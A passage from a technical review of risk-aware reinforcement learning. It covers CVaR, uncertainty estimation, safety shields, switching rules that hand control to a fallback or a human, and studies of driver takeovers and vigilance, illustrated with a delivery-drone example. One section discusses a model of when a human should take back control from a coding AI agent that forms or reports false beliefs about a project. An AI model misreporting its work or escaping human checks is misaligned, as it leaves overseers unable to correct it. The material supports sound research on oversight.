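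Another approach uses moderately bad outcomes to estimate the extreme ones. Extreme value theory shows that, for many distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, fit a curve from this family during training and calculate CVaR from it. In tests on financial hedging with rare extreme market moves, the resulting policies behaved much like ordinary CVaR policies in normal markets and lost less in extreme scenarios.

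Extrapolating from milder losses requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Suppose one landing in ten causes more than 20 points of damage, and the damage in those landings averages 30 points. If large losses become rarer exponentially, the worst 0.1 per cent of landings average about 76 points. If the tail is moderately heavy (a shape parameter of 0.4), they average about 163. Data on milder losses may not be enough to tell which curve is right. Pérez Mendoza and Godin test the fit and use the ordinary estimate when no threshold passes, though they note that passing does not prove the curve right. The method cannot help with the gust, because the drone either delivers normally or is lost, so there are no milder losses to extrapolate from.

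### Training only on the worst runs

The standard way to train a policy for CVaR also makes poor use of data. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the method: the agent collects a batch of runs, discards all but the worst fraction α, and changes its policy to make those runs less likely. At the 5% level, it discards 95% of its experience, including every run that went well.

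The agent sometimes learns nothing from a batch, because the method weights each of the worst runs by the difference between its return and the α-quantile. Suppose α is 0.01 and the agent trains on batches of 1,000 flights. A typical batch has about 20 crashes, each with a return of −200, so the ten worst flights all return −200. The quantile is also −200, so every weight is zero and the policy stays the same, even though the batch contains the solution: a few flights take a detour around the ridge, which earns 8 and never ends in a crash. Only about one batch in 200 would have few enough crashes for the policy to change.

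*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this problem "blindness to success". It proves that if a fraction β of outcomes are stuck at the same bad level, the chance of escaping falls exponentially with β − α. A more cautious setting (a smaller α) therefore makes escape less likely.

*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every run but cuts high returns down to a cap. The right cap is the α-quantile under the best policy, which here is the detour's 8. Flights over the ridge then average 0.98 × 8 − 4 = 3.84 and the detour averages 8, so training to maximize the average return finds the detour. Luo and Delage instead use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α. They add those quantiles to the training objective because an agent can learn them step by step from all its runs. Their method did substantially better than the standard one in tests where they could check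 whether the agent was avoiding risk.

### When ignorance looks like chance

The problems so far come from having too little data about a known kind of risk. A learned critic adds another difficulty because its estimate of chance also reflects how poorly it has been trained. Before training, a quantile network's outputs depend on its random starting weights. For a wind the drone has never flown in, they might all lie between 8 and 12, or they might range from −150 to 60. An agent that hands over control when the spread is wide would keep control in the first case and give it up in the second, even though neither spread has anything to do with the wind.

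The problem remains after some training because, in tasks with many steps, a critic learns partly from its own predictions about later states, so early errors feed into later estimates. *Exploration with Multi-Sample Target Values for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that return distributions come to include uncertainty about the network's parameters in this way, especially at the start of training.

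Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the variance of one network's quantiles is a biased estimate of irreducible uncertainty as long as the data leave several sets of quantiles plausible. They also measured the effect in a small grid, with a choice much like that between the drone and the truck. A short path along a cliff was worth 4.8 on average, but wind had a 5 per cent chance of blowing the agent off. A longer path always gave 4. Two cautious agents applied the same penalty for estimated irreducible uncertainty, one using the biased estimate and the other a corrected one. Both eventually chose the safe path, but the agent with the biased estimate overestimated this uncertainty, so it took longer to find that path and fell off more often before it did, presumably because it overestimated the risk of the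 safe path too.

### Separating the two with an ensemble

The correction uses an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights and often train on different parts of the data. Where the data settle the answer, the networks should agree. Their disagreement therefore measures reducible uncertainty, and the spread of their average distribution measures irreducible uncertainty:

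- reducible part = the variance across networks at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles;
- irreducible part = the variance across quantiles, after averaging the networks at each quantile.

The reducible and irreducible parts add up to the total variance. Suppose two networks each output two quantiles. If both output −200 for the lower quantile and 10 for the upper, their predictions match, and the whole variance of 11,025 is irreducible. If one outputs 10 for both quantiles and the other −200 for both, the total is still 11,025, but all of it is reducible. One network predicts certain success and the other a certain crash, so at least one is wrong, and more data should show which.

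The separation fails when the networks share an error. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, point out that networks that start alike or drift together during training show no disagreement, however wrong they are. To the disagreement, they add the squared distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the outcome it was trying to predict. This catches shared errors but also includes variation due to chance. Even an ensemble that had learned the drone's odds perfectly would predict an average of 5.8 and observe 10 or −200, so the squared distance would average 864, the variance of the outcome of flying. When choosing which past experiences to learn from again, they compensate by dividing by the irreducible part of the uncertainty.

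Evidence on how well ensembles work in practice is mixed. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) describes them as a reliable standard whose disagreement correlates well with true errors. In tests on 57 Atari games, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues' agent had a higher median score than an agent with the same ensemble that chose experiences by prediction error alone. This suggests that the separation carries useful information, but game scores do not show whether either part is accurate. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), a systematic study of networks that estimate their own uncertainty about values, found practical obstacles to representing that uncertainty and passing it from one step to the next.

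Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, found no guarantee that an ensemble's disagreement shrinks as data accumulate, or that it is meaningful in states very different from those in training. Dropout, which randomly switches off units in a network and which ASK uses in place of an ensemble, does worse, because its uncertainty provably does not shrink as it should with more data. A system like ASK could therefore keep asking about a situation it had already learned.

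### CVaR over outcomes and CVaR over models

An agent that separates the two kinds of uncertainty can apply CVaR to either. CVaR measures irreducible risk when applied to the outcomes under a known model. To measure the risk from having the wrong model, the agent can calculate the average return under each of a range of possible models and apply CVaR to those averages.

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR over models. Their agent has a posterior distribution, the probabilities it assigns to different models after seeing the data. At each step, it averages over outcomes under each model, then takes the CVaR of those averages over the posterior. They prove that the resulting value tends to be too low, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of observations N grows.

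Suppose 2 per cent of the logged flights crashed. After 1,000 flights, the value of flying, averaged over the worst 5 per cent of models, is about 3.9, slightly less than the truck's 4. After 10,000 flights it is about 5.2, so the agent flies. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, this agent is cautious only until it has enough data, whereas CVaR over outcomes stays at −74 as the data accumulate.

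The choice also matters when two drones have the same overall chance of crashing. A new drone is equally likely to be sound and never crash, or to have a fault that makes it crash on 4 per cent of flights. Its chance of crashing on the next flight is therefore 2 per cent, the same as the familiar drone's, and both have an average return of 5.8 and a 5% CVaR over outcomes of −74. But the 5% CVaR over models is 5.8 for the familiar drone and 1.6 for the new one, which is the new drone's average return if it has the fault.

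An ensemble of quantile critics can blur the distinction between chance and ignorance, sometimes on purpose. *RACER* (2024), a system for driving a small robot car fast, applies CVaR to an ensemble in a way that also penalises disagreement among the critics. The paper argues that ignorance causes more of the serious failures during training, while chance matters more once the policy has settled. A single cautious score covers both, but a low score does not show which one caused it.

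### What a handover rule can rely on

A rule that only decides whether to go ahead does not need to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Using the truck avoids the 2 per cent risk of a crash whether that risk comes from a gust or from a possible fault. The total does have to be right, and the hospital can check it against the crash rate. Among flights to which the critic assigns a 2 per cent risk, about 2 per cent should crash. The check is slow, since even after 1,000 such flights the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 per cent.

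A low estimate deserves more suspicion than a high one. The flight may be safe, but an untrained network or an ensemble with a shared error could produce the same figure. The rule can guard against this by also counting the similar flights behind the estimate. If the drone has flown only 30 times in such a wind, without a crash, the true crash rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, whatever the critic's output. But someone has to decide which flights are similar, and old flights may no longer be relevant after a change of rotor or route.

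An agent needs more than the total to decide whom to call. For the familiar drone, a mentor with the same information can only choose between the same options. For the new one, a mechanic could look for the fault. If the inspection reduces the payoff by 1 and always gives the right answer, the hospital gets 9 when the drone is sound and 3 when it has to use the truck, an average of 6 with no risk of a crash. An agent that sees only the total would send the truck both times and get a payoff of 4 each time.

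## Thresholds that hand control over and give it back

A switching rule passes control to a fallback when the estimate of the tail exceeds a threshold, and later returns control to the agent. Systems differ in how they set the threshold and how easily the agent regains control.

### A limit on the safety critic

Thananjeyan and colleagues divide a robot's work between two policies. The task policy seeks reward without regard to safety, and the recovery policy learns only to lower the safety critic's estimate. Recovery RL then works as follows at each step:

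1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation if the robot takes that action.
3. If the estimate is within a fixed limit, the robot takes the action. If not, the recovery policy picks a different one.
4. Both policies and the critic learn from the result.

In step 4, the task policy's training data pair the result with the action that policy proposed, even if the robot took the recovery policy's action instead. The task policy can then learn that steering at a wall doesn't bring it closer to its goal. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely finished its task.

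Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, such as crossing a maze without touching the walls and lifting one block without toppling its neighbours. They also tested it on a surgical robot that had to move its tip past obstacles. They scored each method by adding 1 to its number of successes and 1 to its number of violations, then dividing the first by the second. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the physical robot. Most of the other methods used the same critic but trained a single policy to balance reward against safety, so the results are good evidence for using a separate policy for each.

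The score measures how many successes a robot achieves per violation, not how safe it is. A robot with 100 successes and 9 violations scores about the same as one with 50 successes and 4 violations. The limits on the critic, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.35, don't reflect anyone's tolerance for risk either, because Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned them for each task to get the best score. The drone would fly over the ridge without a handover under any of these limits, since its 2 per cent risk is below them all.

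A lower limit would trigger a handover, but the rule depends only on the agent's risk, not on whether the fallback would do better. With a limit of 1 per cent, it would pass every flight to the pilot, even though the pilot has the same 2 per cent chance of crashing as the agent.

In Recovery RL's block-lifting task, the recovery policy was already in control for 95 to 98 per cent of the violations, and in the maze for 83 to 86 per cent. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the same alarm could call a human supervisor where a good recovery policy is hard to learn. A supervisor would help if the recovery policy had acted badly, but not if the harm was already unavoidable or the alarm came too late for anyone to prevent it. Their figures include late alarms among the recovery policy's failures. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was not in control for any of the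 violations because the critic had failed to flag them, so its alarm would not have called a supervisor either.

### Novelty, risk and a stricter rule for handing back

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) hands control to a person instead of a recovery policy. The robot learns by imitating what the person does after taking over. It measures novelty by how much an ensemble of five policies disagree, and risk as 1 minus the estimated, slightly discounted probability that it will complete the task by itself. The risk measure is meant for familiar but delicate moments, such as threading a ring over a peg, where the five policies may agree and still fail.

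The rules for the two directions differ:

- The person takes over if novelty or risk exceeds its upper limit.
- The robot gets control back only if its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below a lower limit.

The user sets these limits indirectly, by stating the share of time steps at which the robot may call. In the experiments this share was 1 per cent, so the system set each upper limit at the 99th percentile of the values in past states. The lower limit for risk is the median. Novelty triggered calls at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent. The total was nearly 2 per cent because each trigger had its own 1 per cent allowance.

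Hoque and colleagues tested the system on the ring task in simulation. The table gives the number of successes after training, first with the robot alone and then with a person available.

| Version | Robot alone | With a person available |
|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 |
| Without the novelty trigger | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| Without the risk trigger | 49/100 | 18/20 |
| Person decides when to step in | 57/100 | 20/20 |

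Both triggers seem to matter, but some of the full system's advantage may come from having more human actions to imitate rather than from better-timed requests for help. It learned from 6,840 human actions, compared with 5,242 without the novelty trigger and 3,623 without the risk trigger. On a harder block-stacking task, the full system succeeded alone 52 times in 100, compared with 8 without the novelty trigger and 31 without the risk trigger. Letting the person decide when to step in did slightly better on that task, with 56 successes.

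Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session on average and the participants found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, an earlier method that calls for help when it expects the robot's action to differ too much from the person's, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and the participants found 20.9 pairs. ThriftyDAgger also called for help less often, 7.9 times compared with 10. In another condition, the participants had no card game, watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in. The robots again completed only 5.1 tasks, and the participants reported more mental effort and frustration than with ThriftyDAgger. This is a small study of one task, but the difference in completed tasks is about twice the reported spread.

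We can learn little about irreducible risk from these gains. ThriftyDAgger's risk measure covers every reason the robot might fail, including its own lack of skill, and the 20 successes out of 20 suggest that a person could avoid nearly all of those failures. Handing over control helps here because the person is better at the task.

The rule for handing back control would work badly if the pilot were only as good as the drone. Suppose the drone calls a pilot at the ridge, and the pilot steers exactly as the drone would have. Their agreement satisfies the first condition, but the risk stays above the median until the drone has crossed the ridge. The pilot therefore keeps control until then without changing the flight.

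### Advice in traffic and a rule for stopping

The self-driving study by Abouelazm and colleagues uses separate triggers for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. At each training step, the agent compares each measure with a fixed percentile of that measure's recent values. If either is higher, the expert drives for a set number of steps, followed by a fixed waiting period before the agent can hand over control again. A budget limits the share of training during which advice is available.

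The trained cars were tested without the expert at three simulated intersections they had not seen before. At a traffic density of 0.75, where 1 is the most vehicles the simulation can hold, the success rate was 0.67 for cars trained without advice and 0.74 for cars trained with it. At full density, the rates were 0.55 and 0.61. Each figure comes from three training runs with a spread of roughly 0.03 to 0.07, so the improvement is plausible but not large compared with the noise.

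The timing of advice mattered as much as its presence. The best version used five steps of advice followed by five without, and a budget of 50 per cent. Giving advice one step at a time brought no gain at a density of 0.75. With a budget of 75 per cent, the success rate fell to 0.64, below the rate without any advice. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this drop to relying too much on the expert.

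An early-stopping rule raised that figure from 0.64 to 0.72. The agent takes back control once its ensemble gives a high enough probability that its own action has a better CVaR than the expert's. The required probability falls with each step of advice. This rule compares the two controllers, which is what a handover should depend on, while a limit on risk considers only the agent. At the 50 per cent budget, however, the rule lowered the success rate from 0.74 to 0.71.

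During training, the expert could see vehicles hidden from the agent, so it could reduce some of the risk that the agent could not. Abouelazm and colleagues removed the expert in their last test. Instead, the trained car braked to a stop whenever its aleatoric uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of the values from a validation set. This fallback used no information that the car lacked. At a density of 0.75, the success rate was 0.76, the highest in the study.

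The gain over 0.74 is well within the noise. A version of the agent that measured epistemic uncertainty differently scored only 0.71 with the stopping rule, below the 0.73 it had reached without the rule at its best setting. The car could already brake as one of its ordinary actions, so the rule gave it no new option. If the gain is real, the learned policy was not cautious enough at those moments, and a better policy could have braked without a separate rule. Stopping may also have let hidden vehicles come into view, in which case the car learned something by waiting.

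### What a percentile fixes

A percentile threshold is convenient because the designer does not need to know the scale of the uncertainty measure, which changes as the agent learns. It also suits a hospital with one pilot on call, because it controls the pilot's workload. But it fixes only how often the agent calls for help, not how much risk the agent accepts.

Suppose the drone calls when a flight is riskier than 99 per cent of past flights. In a calm summer, it might call about flights with a 0.1 per cent chance of crashing. In a stormy winter, it might make flights with a 7 per cent chance without calling, because at least one past flight in a hundred was riskier. If every flight has the same risk, whether 2 per cent or 20 per cent, none is above the 99th percentile and the drone never calls.

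Repeating a situation can test whether an agent defers in order to learn, but a moving percentile also makes the results harder to interpret. While the agent's uncertainty is falling, current values tend to be lower than those in the recent record, so requests become rarer. Once the uncertainty levels off, the rule goes back to flagging a roughly constant share of steps, even if the agent has nothing left to learn.

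### Absolute limits and margins over the safest action

An absolute limit, such as a 1 per cent chance of a crash, does express how much risk the principal accepts. Its weakness is that every available action may exceed it. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore judge each action against the safest one available. A shield is a program that checks the agent's proposed actions against a model of the environment and blocks those that are too dangerous. Theirs allows action a if

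δ × risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action

Here the risk of an action is the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1, any action with up to twice the minimum risk when δ = 0.5, and every action when δ = 0. It always allows at least one action.

The table compares this rule with the alternatives, including a fixed margin over the safest action. The percentages are chances of a crash, and the cells show what each rule permits. There is no truck in the last two rows, and the drone can fly over the ridge or along a valley. The entries for the percentile rule assume that the 99th percentile of crash risk on past flights is 2 per cent.

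| Options | Absolute limit of 1% | Call above the 99th percentile | At most twice the minimum risk | At most 1 point above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly 2%, truck 0% | Truck | Either | Truck | Truck |
| Fly 0.1%, truck 0% | Either | Either | Truck | Either |
| Ridge 2%, valley 1.5% | Neither | Either | Either | Either |
| Ridge 12%, valley 8% | Neither | Call for help | Either | Valley |

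The multiplicative rule is too strict when a riskless option exists, because the limit, twice the risk of the safest option, is then zero. Like the worst-case criterion, it forbids flying however small the risk. The rule is too loose in a storm, where it accepts a 12 per cent risk because the best alternative has a risk of 8 per cent. A fixed margin handles both cases better, but it also accepts any level of risk if the safest option is bad enough.

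Newer shields combine the two ideas. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies an absolute limit first and, if no action meets it, allows only actions close to the safest. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar rule for states where the limit cannot be met. In a storm, the combined rule would send the drone along the valley, provided "close" means a gap of less than 4 points.

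With a risk limit of 1 per cent, a flight with an 8 per cent risk falls outside the hospital's standing permission even if it is the safest action available, so the drone has to call someone with the authority to make an exception.

All these rules depend on accurate risk estimates. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the case where the agent is still learning its model of the environment. Its method keeps a set of plausible transition probabilities and guarantees, with high confidence, that the agent meets the safety limit even under the worst of them. As more data narrow the set, the shield can block fewer actions.

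### Why no shield can enforce a total limit perfectly

Small risks add up, so a rule that checks one action at a time does not limit the risk of a whole task. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that a shield can keep the total risk within a limit of zero without interfering with any policy that already meets that limit. For limits between zero and one, they construct a problem in which no shield can do both.

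The drone example illustrates the proof. Suppose the wind is equally likely to blow from the north or the south, flying has a 2 per cent crash risk in either wind, and the hospital accepts a total risk of 1 per cent per delivery. A drone that flies only in a north wind, or only in a south wind, has a total risk of 1 per cent, which is acceptable. A drone that always flies has a total risk of 2 per cent, which exceeds the limit.

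When the drone proposes to fly in a north wind, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in a south wind. If the shield allows flights in both winds, a drone that always flies will exceed the limit. If it blocks flights in either wind, it interferes with an acceptable policy. Better forecasts of the gust would not solve the problem, because the 2 per cent is already known exactly.

Heck and colleagues describe two simple compromises. An optimistic shield assumes the agent would have been as safe as possible on the paths it did not take, so it allows the flight in both winds and can break the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths and blocks the flight in both winds. A third kind of shield, which would allow the flight in one wind but not the other, starts by allowing only the safest actions, then adds choices from a log of past behaviour as long as the total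 stays within the limit.

In one test, a simulated delivery drone that ignored safety crashed with probability 0.24, above the limit of 0.2. A shield that allowed any action within a fixed margin of the safest one blocked nothing, so the drone still exceeded the limit. A shield that allowed only the safest actions prevented every crash but permitted just 21 per cent of the drone's choices. The shield built from a log permitted 66 per cent and brought the crash probability to exactly 0.2.

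This result is useful when the odds are known, because the method assumes a complete and correct model. But the order of the log affects which choices the shield adds. If the first entry is a flight in a north wind, the drone may fly in north winds and never in south winds. A hospital might prefer to use its 1 per cent on the most urgent deliveries, and it would then have to put those first in the log.

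### Flicker between controllers

A single threshold can make control pass rapidly back and forth. Suppose the drone hands control to the pilot when its estimated risk is above 2 per cent and takes it back otherwise, and successive estimates are 1.9, 2.1, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and 2.1 per cent. The pilot takes over three times in six steps, although the situation has barely changed. If the estimate has to fall below 1.5 per cent before the drone gets control back, the pilot takes over once and stays in control.

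Engineers call this use of two thresholds hysteresis. ThriftyDAgger's lower limit for handing back control is an example. Recovery RL uses one limit for both handovers, so its task policy gets control back as soon as it proposes an action within that limit. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses hysteresis with a safe controller that steadies a machine. The ordinary controller resumes only when a measure of the machine's distance from its resting point has fallen to a set fraction of its value at the edge of the safe region.

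Flicker can be dangerous as well as annoying. Two controllers that are each stable can produce an unstable system if control switches between them too fast, because each switch can cause a brief disturbance that the new controller has no time to damp. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore sets a minimum time, called the dwell time, that the safe controller must stay in charge. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a condition for the length of this time τ in steps:

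τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

Here κ is the largest factor by which a disturbance can grow after a switch, and ρ is the factor by which it shrinks at each later step. If a disturbance can double and then shrinks by 10 per cent per step, each controller must keep control for at least seven steps.

Delaying the return of control to the agent is usually harmless, but a late handover can prevent a rescue. Abouelazm and colleagues' agent cannot ask for advice during its cooldown, however high its uncertainty is. That is acceptable in a simulator, where a collision only ends the episode. A drone in service should be able to hand over control at any moment and should wait only before taking it back.

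### Triggers that come too late

A threshold set at an appropriate level of risk can still trigger the handover too late. In the maze, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5 and a limit of 0.15. A collision that is certain to happen in three steps then has a value of 0.5³ = 0.125, which is within the limit, so the recovery policy takes over only when the collision is two steps away. A discount factor closer to 1 gives an earlier warning, but they found that if the factor is too high, the critic's risk estimates rise in so many states that they barely distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

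Jansen and colleagues' shield looks ten steps ahead. In a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without it. Ghosts can take more than ten steps to surround the player, so by the time the shield detects the danger, every move may be bad. Looking further ahead would not necessarily help, because errors in the model accumulate, and over an unlimited horizon the probability of an eventual violation is often 1 whatever the agent does.

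*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) pairs a fast but unproven controller with a slower one that engineers have certified. A monitor checks the drone's state at regular intervals and switches to the certified controller while that controller still has time to gain control. The fast controller resumes only when the drone is inside a smaller region that the monitor treats as safer, which also reduces rapid switching between the two.

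Waiting until the last safe moment to hand over control gives the agent the most freedom. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review, describes a method called gatekeeper that does this by testing plans in which the agent continues for a while and the backup then takes over. The agent stays in control as long as one of these plans passes the safety check. This works well if the backup is software that can respond at once, but a pilot who needs eight seconds to understand the situation must be alerted at least eight seconds before the last safe moment.

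Even a perfectly timed alarm during flight may not help against the gust, because the gust may be too strong for the certified controller as well. Desai and colleagues' drone study leaves out wind, so its guarantee does not cover such a gust. If nothing during flight gives warning of the gust, the trigger has to act before take-off.

### When stopping is dangerous

Many switching rules assume that the agent can wait safely for its fallback. Hoque and colleagues' simulator paused until the person pressed a key, so a slow response could not damage anything. A real robot arm holding a ring can often pause too, but a car that stops in the middle of an intersection can block traffic or get hit from behind. Abouelazm and colleagues count timeouts as failures, along with collisions and leaving the road, so a car that waited forever would not score well. But their combined figure does not show how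 many collisions the stopping rule prevented or how many timeouts it caused.

A drone cannot hover for long while it waits for a pilot, because hovering uses charge that it may need to reach a landing place. Desai and colleagues give their drone a separate battery safety module that ends the mission and lands the drone when the charge is low.

Hovering also adds exposure to the wind. Suppose the drone has a 2 per cent chance of crashing if it crosses the ridge, and a 0.3 per cent chance for each minute it hovers in the same wind. If a pilot takes ten minutes to respond, the wait alone carries about a 3 per cent chance of a crash. If the pilot then flies the same route with the same skill, the total risk is about 5 per cent. Crossing at once would have been safer, and so would landing immediately if there was a clear place to land. A fallback that is safe on the ground may be the worst choice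 in the air, so the threshold for a handover in flight has to include the risk of the wait.

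## What human control costs and how reliable it is

The drone example has so far used a fixed cost of 1 per handover and mostly assumed that the person taking over is alert. In practice, the cost grows the longer the person stays in control, and their performance depends on how much warning they get and how long they have been watching. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* models the costs in detail for a long coding project in which control can pass back and forth between a person and an AI agent.

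### A model with two modes

In the human mode, a person directs the project with AI assistance and decides how much effort to spend checking the AI's work. In the autonomous mode, a fixed AI policy chooses every action, with only a slight automatic check. Human control costs 3.25 per unit of time, plus up to 1.25 for checking, while AI control costs 1.5. Both modes also have a cost that grows with the amount of work.

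Things go wrong through incidents of two kinds. In one, the AI forms or reports a false belief about the project, such as that a setup step is missing when it is there. In the other, it tries something invalid, such as reading a file at the wrong path. The rate of each kind is

incident rate = baseline + (1 − checking effort) × effect of past incidents

Each incident temporarily raises the chance of more incidents, because the AI then uses its own mistakes as information. Full checking removes this effect but doesn't change the baseline chance of an incident.

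The controller chooses the rate of switching between modes, not the exact moment of each switch. At a rate of 2, for example, the switch happens after half a unit of time on average. The model subtracts 0.2 for each switch and a further amount for keeping the rate high. It also subtracts a volatility penalty of 25 times the sum of the squared movements in the project's quality. Like variance, this penalises sudden improvements as well as losses.

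The evidence that incidents cluster comes from logs of coding agents on five software projects. The paper fits one model that uses past incidents to predict new ones and one that does not, then compares them on 78 held-out sessions containing 52 incidents. The first model predicted the timing of incidents better, by 10.0 units of log likelihood (90 per cent interval 3.0 to 17.6). A second data set, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions, also showed a gain.

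This is modest evidence. The incident labels are provisional, and the paper calls the analysis exploratory. Better prediction also does not show that one mistake causes the next, because a hard session would produce several mistakes close together even if none caused another. The log data also provide no test of whether a person's checking stops one mistake from leading to another.

### What the simulated controller does

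The rest of the evidence comes from a simulator built so that checking works. A policy learns by trial and error when to switch, how hard to check and what to do while the human is in charge. The table gives average scores over 4,096 simulated runs. Each score counts all benefits and costs, and less negative is better.

| Policy | Run starts under AI control | Run starts under human control |
|---|---|---|
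| Learned, with memory of when incidents happened | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned, without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Human always in control | – | −96.0 |

Switching at the right times does better than either fixed arrangement, but poorly timed switching can be worse than none. When the human started in control, the learned policy without the memory scored below constant human control, and of the eight learning methods compared, only the one in the top row scored above it. Each score comes from a single trained policy, so retraining might change the gap.

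The share of time the human is in control depends heavily on how much past incidents raise the risk of new ones. When the AI starts in control, the human's share is 0.9 per cent if this effect is half its normal strength, 46.4 per cent at normal strength and 73.6 per cent at one and a half times normal strength. The fixed cost of human control matters about as much. When it rises from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level, the human's share falls from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent, and the share of runs with a burst of at least three incidents close together rises from 36.7 to 57.4 per cent.

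A higher switching fee tends to keep control with whoever starts with it. When the fee rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the human's share of control falls slightly if the AI starts, from 45.4 to 43.0 per cent, but rises from 58.1 to 82.5 per cent if the human starts. A high fee is therefore a reason to choose the initial controller carefully.

The model's baseline corresponds to irreducible risk. It produces an average of 4.8 incidents over a run of 8 time units, however much anyone checks. Runs in which the human was in control 99.6 per cent of the time still averaged 4.9 incidents. The gust over the ridge is a baseline incident because its chance does not depend on what happened on the last flight. Checking does not make it less likely, since checking helps in this model by stopping one mistake from leading to another.

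### What the model assumes about people

The most important assumption is that supervision works, so that a person who chooses a checking effort of 0.9 removes 90 per cent of the contagion, as reliably at the end of a run as at the start. To support this, the paper cites experiments in which human feedback helped language models repair code, though how much it helped depended on the quality of the feedback.

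It also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident as soon as it happens. If detection takes time, incidents can build up before anyone reacts. The paper leaves this case to future work.

The model also does not cover emergency stops. Even at the highest switching rate it allows, which is 4, the wait averages a quarter of a time unit and is longer than that in 37 per cent of cases. According to the paper, critical incidents may need an immediate override, which would have to be a separate mechanism.

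Research on drivers, radar operators and programmers gives some idea of how well these assumptions hold.

### Taking over a moving car

The largest recent data set on takeovers comes from ordinary roads. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips from 364 drivers supervising cars that controlled their own speed and steering. They examined 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following the car ahead. (These are not the Wang and Zhou who applied CVaR over models.)

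In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the one in front when the driver took control. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the two cars would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

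These figures show that danger can peak just after a handover, so an agent that hands over at the last safe moment leaves no margin for the first second or two of human control. Taking over was not necessarily a mistake. The gap was already shrinking and would have kept shrinking under any controller until the brakes took effect. Without the takeover, it might have shrunk further.

These drivers mostly chose when to take over, and in about two thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had begun to act before the system switched off. Drivers need longer when a request to take over is unexpected. Wang and Zhou cite an earlier study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. A system that allows only as much time as the average driver needs would leave many slower drivers without enough.

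How well a driver takes over can depend on how much warning they get and how long they look away beforehand. *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) describes a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers got either five or seven seconds' warning of a hazard. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but handled the takeover worse. In another simulator study the paper describes, drivers who took long looks at something else were slower to take over and more likely to crash than those who took frequent short looks.

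Knowing more about the surroundings does not reliably fix this. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews studies in which drivers who were more aware of the traffic got their hands back on the wheel sooner, but did not consistently brake or steer better afterwards. Mental load and stress seemed to matter more. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) cites work in which heavy traffic made drivers come closer to colliding and crash more often after a takeover. An agent is most likely to call for help in such conditions, so a person's record in calm conditions will overstate how well they do when called.

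How much warning drivers need before taking control remains unsettled. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, describes only in qualitative terms how the result relates to the time available and the time drivers take to respond.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

A supervisor may also have to notice danger that the agent does not flag. Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the Second World War, when radar operators got worse at spotting targets as a watch went on. In Norman Mackworth's original two-hour task, the decline was clearest after 30 minutes, and later experiments found it after as little as five, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*. *Underload on the Road* puts most of the decline in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement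 Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 per cent over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

People also miss more targets and respond more slowly when targets are rare. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* connects this with the 1999 Paddington rail disaster in Britain, in which a slow response to a stop signal let a train run another 600 metres into the path of an oncoming train.

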